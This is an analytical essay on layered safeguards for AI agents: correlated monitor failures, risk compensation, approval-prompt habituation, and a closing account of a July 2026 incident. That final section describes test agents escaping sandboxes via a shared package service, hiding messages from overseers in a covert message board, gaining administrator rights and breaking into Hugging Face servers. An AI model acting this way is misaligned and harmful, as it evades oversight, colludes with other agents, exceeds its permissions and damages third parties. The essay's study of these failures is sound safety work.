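An agent that can't delete the database poses no risk of deleting it, however many customers use the agent. If a monitor stops 99 of every 100 deletions and use then grows a thousandfold, ten times as many deletions will get through as occurred before the monitor was added. The licensing argument is therefore a reason to prefer removing a hazard where that is feasible. The analogy with a climber who goes higher when protected doesn't support this preference, because partly removing an AI's hazards can also lead to riskier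 deployment.

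## Whether the layers fail independently

The more a set of safeguards reduces risk, the more extra use it can justify. The obvious way to estimate the combined effect of several layers is to multiply their miss rates. Suppose a filter, a monitor and an approval step each miss 10 percent of dangerous events. If the misses are independent, all three layers will miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent, of those events.

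Now suppose that 2 percent of dangerous events share a condition that defeats all three layers, such as a script with a misleading summary on which all three rely. Each layer still misses 10 percent overall, so testing the layers one at a time gives the same results as before. Let *q* be the chance that a layer misses an event without the shared condition:

0.02 + 0.98 × *q* = 0.10, so *q* ≈ 0.082

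Chance that all three miss = 0.02 + 0.98 × *q*³ ≈ 0.0205

About 2.05 percent of dangerous events now get through, about twenty times as many as before, so the layers reduce the risk by a factor of about 49 instead of 1,000.

Adding a layer with the same weakness as the existing ones barely helps. Every layer in the table misses 10 percent of events, and only the proportion of misses they share varies.

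| Share of each layer's misses due to the shared condition | Three layers miss together | Four layers miss together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 0.51% |
| 20% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, states the general rule that when each barrier is reliable on its own, even a small common cause can account for most joint failures.

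Layers can also fail together without sharing any part, because some events are hard for all of them. Suppose each of three layers misses 2 percent of easy events and 82 percent of hard ones, and a tenth of events are hard. Each layer misses 10 percent of events overall, but all three miss the same event about 5.5 percent of the time. Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty are enough to make separately written programs fail together.

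### How engineers estimate common-cause failure

Nuclear engineers estimate common-cause failure largely from records of past failures. They first group components that a single cause might disable, such as pumps of the same make maintained by the same crew. According to NRC guidance, staff at Idaho National Laboratory then search plant failure reports for common-cause events, code them in a database and use the data to estimate how often components fail together. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives estimates based on data through 2020.

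The simplest estimate is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. In the opening example it is 20 percent, because the shared condition accounts for 2 percentage points of each layer's 10 percent failure rate. More detailed models also include the number of components each event disabled, since losing two pumps out of four is less serious than losing all four.

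These estimates are rough because events that disable a whole group are rare and engineers have to judge which components belong together. The estimates can be too high or too low, and the NRC warns that some uncertainties could lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure.

AI developers don't seem to have a comparable record of joint failures. Even if they started one, last year's counts might not apply to this year's safeguards because developers replace their models so often. The philosopher Leonard Dung told Foom, a science journalism website, that there had "not been much systematic thinking" about what defense in depth means for AI. He was surprised that he and his co-author, Florian Mai, had to start it.

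### Seven techniques, seven ways to fail

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* covers seven alignment techniques, which are ways to build or train a model so that it does not cause harm. Dung and Mai had no failure data, so they had to reason about which conditions would cause which techniques to fail.

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training favors the kinds of answer they rate highly.
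- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model that follows written principles to do some or all of the rating.
- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on labels from a less capable supervisor, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
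- Scientist AI, the design from Bengio and colleagues, would explain and predict without having goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for AI assistants, and developers train a stronger assistant on the combined result.

The seven failure modes are conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

- Safety tax: developers can't or won't pay what the technique costs.
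- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
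- Generalization: what a model learned in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

"Yes" in the table means that the technique is vulnerable to the condition.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
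| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. According to this table, adding the other two to RLHF doesn't protect against any condition that RLHF alone can't withstand.

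Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses, but they carry a high safety tax. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies, which fear falling behind, will accept it, and suggest that publicly funded projects might. They also see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because only dangerous generalization defeats both. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice or fits with current training methods.

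Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and some entries in their table are debatable. For instance, the table doesn't list deception or collusion as weaknesses of iterated amplification, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Counting both would give it four weaknesses instead of two.

The table also contains no probabilities, so it doesn't show how often techniques would fail together. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to deception and still fail with different models. The table covers only techniques that shape the model itself. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, safety tests and other controls around a model, which they consider promising additions because they work differently. Their result is a good reason to distrust a stack of similar training methods, but it is much weaker evidence about a trained model inside a sandbox with a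 separate backup.

### What AI safeguards share

The most obvious common cause of failure is using the same base model to act and to review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers generative models that write, defend and test software. If the models are alike, some defects will escape every stage. The paper also cites evidence that models used as judges favor models similar to themselves. If the booking company's monitor runs on the same model as its agent, whatever makes the agent mistake the live database for the test copy could mislead the monitor too.

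Buying the monitor from another company may not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

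Independent votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

With *k* = 9 judges and φ = 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of this kind could never raise that number above about 2.6.

More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weaker open models to a panel of leading ones roughly doubled the number of independent votes, but a majority vote of the three leading models alone was still the most accurate.

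Shared training data is a plausible explanation, since companies train on much of the same text with similar methods. But Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause, and both studies measured votes on general questions rather than decisions to block an agent.

Redundancy can still be useful when errors are shared, as a 1986 experiment and its recent repetition show. Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write the same missile-launch program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with the 115 expected if errors were independent. One common mistake, made by agents from different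 companies and in different programming languages, was to use the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and let the majority decide, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio 419 times. Voting apparently removed the mistakes that only one program made and left those that several shared. The benefit was substantial, but much smaller than multiplying the programs' failure rates would suggest.

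Safeguards that use different models can still depend on one credential or service. At the booking company, the agent's credential could open both the database and its backup. If the monitor and the approval step both run on one internal server, anyone who takes over that server defeats both. A shared service in OpenAI's test environment was this kind of weak point in the July 2026 incident covered later. The people involved are not independent either. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that someone who knows a colleague is also checking may check less carefully.

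As AI models become more capable, many safeguards can weaken together. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Better models could also make each reviewer more accurate, but reviewers could then have a larger share of their remaining errors in common, as the leading models did in the voting study.

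### Testing for independence

The basic test is to run every layer on the same dangerous events and compare how often the layers miss together with the product of their individual miss rates. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, did this with 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

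| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected to miss together | Actually missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang also calculates how many independent layers would produce the observed joint miss rate, by dividing the logarithm of that rate by the logarithm of the typical single miss rate. The two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules with one judge to about 2. By the same formula, the three layers in the opening example are equivalent to 1.7. Judges from different vendors did not do clearly better than judges from the same vendor.

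The rules probably added so much because they don't use a language model. But they missed 53 percent of actions involving cloud systems, which they were not written to cover. On risky commands that another research team collected, the rules and judges were only about halfway to independence.

Improving one layer can also fail to improve the whole stack. Adding rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that panels of three judges had missed, so a company that tested only the rules would have seen a clear improvement where the stack had none.

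Even for the rules and judges, Yang says only that the test detected no correlation. Only seven actions in the table got past both the rules and the judge, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Better safeguards make correlation harder to detect because they produce fewer joint misses. If three layers together let through 0.1 percent of dangerous events, a test with 560 such events would produce an average of 0.56 joint misses. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1 percent, a company would need to test about 3,000 dangerous events and find no joint misses.

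A single correlation figure can't replace a count of the cases that the layers miss together. Hossain and colleagues simulated a failure among judges with the same bias by reversing some of the correct answers. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 even as the majority's decisions became less reliable. Results also depend on how testers score a safeguard. One of Yang's judges often sent an action to a person instead of blocking it, and five conclusions reversed depending on whether that counted as a catch. A referral shouldn't count if nobody is there to review the action.

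Engineers can find shared credentials and services without waiting for rare events. In a rehearsal, they can shut down one service or give a tester one credential, then see how many layers fail. They can then replace some of the shared parts. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends protection channels that measure different things or use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. The booking company could pair its AI monitor with fixed rules, keep the backup in a separate cloud account, and have the engineer read the script instead of the agent's summary.

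It should also record which model each layer actually uses. For one of Yang's judges, the vendor supplied a different version from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches, usually without any sign in the transcript. A company could believe its agent and monitor run on different models when they run on the same one.

None of these figures applies to a determined attacker who adapts to the safeguards, because Yang's test didn't include one. In the opening example, the shared condition affected 2 percent of dangerous events. An attacker who discovers that condition can create it every time, and all three layers will then miss every attack. Testers therefore need to attack the whole stack at once to look for one method that gets past every layer.

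### Removing every route

Complete hazard removal avoids the problem of layers failing together, but it has to cover every route to harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking one pathway can reduce its risk, but that nobody should claim a lower overall risk without checking for other routes and shared vulnerabilities.

The booking company might withhold the credential and still leave the agent other ways to delete data. The agent could find a copy of the credential in a configuration file, write a script that an automatic release system runs with administrator rights, or ask another agent that has access. If withholding the credential prevented 90 percent of accidental deletions, this partial removal of the hazard would protect the company no better than a monitor that misses one deletion in ten.

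Closing off one route would do less to stop an agent that keeps looking for a way to finish its task, because the agent can try another. One mistake can also undermine several removals. For example, an engineer who works from an incomplete list of accounts will overlook the same account each time she cuts the agent's permissions.

For powers such as deletion, the company can at least list the accounts that can erase the database and try to reach each one from the agent's position. That takes far less work than collecting 3,000 dangerous events. Knowledge is harder to check, because even a model trained on filtered data, like those of O'Brien and colleagues, can use a passage it looks up, and nobody can list every place where such a passage might appear.

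## Whether people and organizations use up added safety

Even if the booking company knew exactly how often its monitor and approval step fail together, it would not know how much safer they make it, because that also depends on how people behave once the safeguards are running. If engineers read scripts less carefully, or managers give the agent more to do, the company works faster or uses the agent more but loses part of the added protection. Researchers call this risk compensation and have argued about it since the 1970s, mostly in connection with cars. They disagree most about how much of the added safety people use up.

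### Partial and full offset

The economist Sam Peltzman started the modern debate in 1975 with a study of the safety equipment that American regulators required in new cars, such as seat belts and padded instrument panels. He assumed that drivers weigh the risk of death against "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills. Equipment that makes crashes less deadly makes fast driving less dangerous, so the theory predicts that drivers will do more of it. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, notes that the theory does not predict how much more, so the change in driving might offset a tenth of the added safety or all of it.

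Peltzman's data, which ran from 1947 to 1972, suggested that drivers offset all of the added safety. He found no effect on the highway death rate and a shift in the burden of accidents from drivers to pedestrians. Later researchers mostly accepted his theory but rejected his estimates. Crandall and Graham extended the data to 1981 and added more variables. They found some extra danger to pedestrians and cyclists, but far too little to offset the lives saved inside cars. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, says flatly that others have proved Peltzman's results wrong.

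The psychologist Gerald Wilde made the stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), the theory is that each person has a target level of risk. People compare the risk they feel with this target and adjust their behavior until the two match, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. On this theory, a safety measure helps only until people get used to it, unless it changes how much risk they want.

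Supporters of the theory often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply, then accident rates returned to their old level within about a year. That fits Wilde's theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that people are careful in unfamiliar surroundings. Critics complain that Wilde never explained how to measure a person's target level of risk, which makes the theory hard to test. As a partial test, Evans and Graham studied traffic deaths in all 50 American states from 1975 to 1987 and found that seat-belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8 percent. Evans and Graham rejected risk homeostasis because the drop was in line with what engineers had predicted.

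For the licensing argument, full offset is only the break-even point, where extra exposure exactly cancels the added protection. Neither theory predicts that protected people end up worse off than before, but other people can. For example, a driver's seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, who bear some of the danger if the driver speeds up.

### Brakes, belts, helmets and masks

The best evidence for compensation comes from antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer while braking hard. A taxi company in Munich fitted them to part of its fleet, and Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared those taxis with otherwise identical ones for several years. Vrolix reports that drivers with the new brakes drove faster, took sharper turns, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where somebody had to swerve or brake to avoid a collision. Their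 accident rate was slightly higher, but the difference could have been chance, so they apparently used up all of the added safety and no more.

Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the road between Oslo and its airport and surveyed the drivers. Taxis with antilock brakes followed the car in front by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. The taxis were already in service, so the two groups of drivers may have differed in other ways. Taxi drivers also earn more by driving faster, so they have more reason than ordinary commuters to exploit better brakes.

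Crash statistics are harder to interpret. Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads, antilock brakes made a car 32 percent less likely to hit the car ahead and 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in being hit from behind probably has little to do with reckless driving, since a car that stops faster gives the driver behind less time to react. On dry roads, however, cars with antilock brakes were 23 percent more likely to run into a moving car in front, which is difficult to explain unless their drivers were following more closely or going faster.

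The results for seat belts are less consistent. Britain made them compulsory for drivers in January 1983. Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers then fell by 23 percent, while deaths rose by 7.8 percent among pedestrians and 13.4 percent among cyclists. They were cautious about attributing the increases to the law. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later used data on how many people wore belts in every US jurisdiction, and allowed for the possibility that dangerous roads affect belt use as well as the reverse. They found that belts reduced deaths overall, though by much less than the government had estimated, and found no significant support for compensation, according to their abstract as reprinted in *Seat Belt Usage and Compensating Behavior* (Schneier, 2008). Deaths are an imprecise measure of careless driving, because a belt can turn a fatal crash into a minor one, which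 the study would not count.

Studies of bicycle helmets give different answers depending on their method. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, gave volunteers what they said was an eye tracker, mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, even though a helmet could not protect them from anything there. But *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, found little sign of increased risk taking among actual cyclists. One of those meta-analyses estimated nearly the same protective effect after adjusting for possible risk compensation.

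During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials worried that masks would make people careless about keeping their distance. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence either way. People chose to stand closer to someone in a mask in 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, but they stood at the same distance or farther away in 5 of 6 field experiments. The field results probably deserve more weight, since most laboratory volunteers only said how close they would like to stand to a figure on a screen, with no danger of infection.

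Findings on whether people went out more are more directly relevant to licensing because they concern exposure. Of ten natural experiments (comparisons between places or periods with different mask rules), five found that people left home more when masks were compulsory, four found no change and one found that they stayed home more. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data to estimate that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and visited restaurants more. They could not say whether the virus spread more or less as a result. People wearing masks may therefore have been at least as careful around others as before, but met more of them.

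### Hedlund's four conditions

In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, Hedlund described risk compensation as the theory that people "use up" added safety by taking riskier actions. He proposed four conditions that make this behavior more likely: people notice the safety measure, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behavior, and they are free to change it. These conditions account fairly well for the difference between brakes and seat belts, because drivers feel better brakes at every corner but don't notice a seat belt doing anything until there is a crash.

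A company that deploys an AI agent usually meets all four conditions. It notices the safeguards because it chose them, and often because a vendor advertised them. A monitor that replaces approval prompts has an immediate effect, since engineers no longer have to stop and click. The company's motive is money, or fear that a competitor will move faster. It also has the freedom to change its behavior, because it decides which credentials the agent gets and how many tasks it runs, with far less outside control than drivers face from speed limits and police.

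Some safeguards don't meet the conditions. Customers who have never heard that a developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data are unlikely to change their behavior because of it. A backup doesn't affect an engineer's daily work, so it may not make her more careless, but it may still persuade her manager to approve the agent.

Hedlund's conditions indicate when to expect compensation, but not how large it will be. They do suggest taking away the freedom to compensate as a precaution. If the booking company fixes the agent's permissions before installing the monitor, and requires someone outside the project to approve any change, the engineers can't trade the monitor's protection for a more powerful credential.

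### Extra guards at nuclear plants

The licensing argument fits companies better than it fits drivers. A driver adjusts speed by feel, while a manager deliberately decides how much exposure to accept and often has to justify that decision. The manager is also less likely to be the one who gets hurt.

Scott Sagan's work on organizations is the usual reference here. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan warned that adding guards could backfire in three ways:

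- Common-mode error: each new guard might be working for the terrorists, and one insider may be enough to defeat the whole force. Extra engines on an aircraft likewise raise the chance of a fire in at least one of them.
- Social shirking: guards who know that others are watching pay less attention.
- Overcompensation: people who think the extra protection has made them safer take on more danger.

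Overcompensation is the organizational version of risk compensation, and the closest of the three to licensing.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had shown only that the number of guards needs careful thought. There were no public data on how strong these effects are, and Sagan's pessimistic curves depended on the numbers he assumed. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn kept the 75 percent starting point but multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, for each guard added. The force fails only if every guard fails, so *n* guards with individual effectiveness *e* stop an attack with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This gives the following results.

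| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A force of six guards is useless under Sagan's assumption, but under Bunn's it is better than a force of one or two, even though every guard is shirking. Bunn thinks multiplication is more realistic, because many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't believe that the sixth guard makes the rest worthless.

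More guards can also make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but they might stay and fight in a larger force. A larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes a single traitor less dangerous. But Bunn points out drawbacks that Sagan had not mentioned. Plants in a hurry to add guards may skimp on background checks and training, or make existing guards work longer hours. He recommends settling the matter with data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already hold, in which both sides use weapons like those in laser tag.

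Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's ideas with a computer simulation in *How a System Backfires*. In the model, administrators hire guards whenever security seems too low. If hiring changes nothing else, security climbs to the level they want. But if the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed, a larger force contains more infiltrators, and each guard is also more likely to be one. Security then rises for a while but falls before reaching the goal, and the administrators respond by hiring even more guards.

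The simulation supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode error made the system backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it made it easy for a common-mode error to do great damage. Ghaffarzadegan built the model mostly from Sagan's own hypotheses and used no records of real attacks, so the results show only that these effects follow from plausible assumptions.

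The result on overcompensation is still useful. A company could expand an agent's use because of its safeguards and see no harm for months, until a weakness shared by all the layers caused them to fail at once. By then the agent might have access to every database the company owns. Months without an accident would therefore be poor evidence that the expansion was safe.

### The safety lamp and the levee

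The miner's safety lamp is a well-known case of a safeguard that seems to have led to greater exposure to danger. Early in the nineteenth century, coal miners worked by candlelight, and the flame could ignite methane seeping from the coal. Humphry Davy's lamp of 1815 enclosed the flame in wire gauze, which cooled the burning gas enough to keep the fire from spreading. Mine owners then used the lamp to work seams that had been too gassy for candles. In 1835 an explosion at Wallsend killed 102 men and boys in a seam that could be worked only with safety lamps.

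A parliamentary committee reported the same year that mining accidents in Durham and Northumberland had killed 538 people in the eighteen years after the lamp's introduction, compared with 447 in the eighteen years before. These figures are weak evidence that the lamp increased deaths, because Britain was burning more coal, so more men were underground and the mines were getting deeper. The lamp could also fail if the gauze was damaged or the air current was strong. There is fairly good historical evidence that the lamp allowed mining in dangerous seams, but it is much less certain that more miners died than would have without it.

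Levees are thought to have a similar effect. The geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that flood defenses encourage people to settle on floodplains. A levee holds back ordinary floods, so the land behind it looks safe and people build there. When a flood does come over the top, it destroys far more than it would have before the levee was built.

After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the US Army Corps of Engineers planned a new system of levees. According to the planning scholar Raymond Burby, roughly four-fifths of the benefits the Corps used to justify the project were to come from new development on land the levees would protect. This is unusually direct evidence that the planners expected the levees to increase exposure to floods and counted the increase as a benefit. Many of the neighborhoods behind those levees flooded in Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

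It is harder to say how much of the building the levees caused. Governments put levees where they expect a city to grow, and New Orleans might have spread onto low ground anyway, as many unprotected towns have done. The new houses also benefited the people who lived in them for forty years. Both cases make it plausible that organizations engage in licensing, but neither proves that the safeguard did more harm than good.

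### How people supervise AI agents

Direct evidence about AI comes mostly from Anthropic. By default, its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve each command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts the change at roughly 750 sessions.

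Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners (a turn is one uninterrupted stretch of the agent's work). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may well be right, though an interruption, like an alert, can come too late.

These figures don't show risk compensation, because nobody added a safeguard. Users may have learned from experience that the agent was reliable, and those who distrusted it may have stopped using it, which would make the remaining experienced users more trusting as a group. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, and Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more independence than users gave them.

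The approval prompts quickly lost effectiveness as a safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 percent. A quarter of sessions began with the prompts switched off. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show whether users were reading the prompts. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts.

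The testers had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment, and would probably have been more careful with a live database. Even so, the decline during a session is strong evidence of habituation, in which people stop noticing something they see repeatedly. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes the same problem at Cursor, another maker of coding agents. Habituation differs from risk compensation because it doesn't require anyone to feel safer. But it would affect the booking company in much the same way if the manager approved the agent believing that an engineer would read every command.

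Anthropic's solution was to have another model review the agent's actions and block the dangerous ones. This "auto mode" stopped 89 percent of the commands in the same test. It also increases exposure by design, and the company recommends it partly because people can leave the agent working for hours. One customer, the robotics company Nuro, runs research agents overnight. The safeguard is clearly making longer unsupervised use acceptable, which is the closest the data on AI agents comes to documenting licensing.

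The test results give a rough idea of how much extra use would cancel the benefit of auto mode. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands, and auto mode let through 116. If those rates held in ordinary work, the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before auto mode let more through than manual approval did. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. That increase is far less than eightfold, but the number of completed changes doesn't capture every source of added risk. For example, a company that gave the agent a more powerful credential because of auto mode could increase its risk considerably without completing any more changes.

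The net effect on risk depends on the user. People who had already switched off the prompts gain protection and may not use the agent more than before. Someone who reads every command and catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones gains nothing from a reviewer that catches 89 percent, so any extra use adds to the risk. Anthropic called an earlier version of auto mode "arguably a regression" for such people, and it still recommends that they review high-stakes changes themselves. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands got through.

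Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This counts against the idea that users cancel out all the added protection by taking more risks. But users chose their own mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it can't show whether total harm rose or fell as people used the agent more.

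The closest experimental parallel for how people rely on automation again comes from cars. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car in front, but the systems in these studies could not detect a stationary queue. Vrolix describes a simulator study in which drivers using the system braked too late for such a queue and crashed more often than drivers without it, even though the researchers had told them about the limitation. In another study, 4 of 12 drivers hit the car in front when the system failed. The samples were small and the technology is decades old, but an engineer could easily make the same mistake with a monitor that has worked all year.

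No published experiment seems to have tested whether a visible safeguard makes people give an AI agent more power. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups of engineers the same agent and the same monitor, telling only one group about the monitor, and comparing the permissions each group grants. Evidence about companies is even scarcer, since managers rarely record what they would have done without a safeguard. The claim that safeguards lead companies to expand their use of AI agents therefore rests mainly on analogy with taxis, mines and floodplains.

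## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The fullest record of safeguards failing around AI agents comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, which evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation with the research group Redwood Research. The latter, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did and how they reasoned, based mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI put the effectiveness of the safeguards out of scope, so nearly everything known about the safeguards comes from OpenAI.

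### The test and its sandbox

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The company uses such tests to learn how dangerous a model could be before deciding which safeguards a release needs. It switched off the filters that normally block hacking because the tests show little about a model's skill if it can't attempt an attack.

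With the filters off, safety depended mostly on the sandbox. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet connection, so they installed ordinary software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory had internet access and downloaded the packages for them. Many training runs and tests shared one Artifactory credential, an arrangement that OpenAI says was "by design".

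About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also a public product.

### From the first note to the restart

On May 8, during a training run, an agent got a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files and failed, but left a file of its own behind. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. By May 13 more agents had found such notes and were adding to them. The shared credential was enough to let agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchange messages through Artifactory.

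On May 26, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

Agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory on June 26. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning on the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and recognized that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The run continued until the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory late on July 4.

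On July 5, responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. That day and the next, they removed the shared credential from new research work, blocked the functions that agents had exploited, and restricted the requests agents could send. They also rebuilt Artifactory from scratch, which erased the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response did not know about the board or understand how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on July 7.

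### The break-in

The first attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed, but a later one succeeded just after midnight UTC on July 8, about 47 hours after the service came back. Later that day the agents had a new message board made of folder names, which worked without the credential OpenAI had taken away. On July 9 an agent broke out of its immediate container and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead.

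On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them to the message board. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran code on 41 servers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to part of the infrastructure, and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI says they went from one server to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack.

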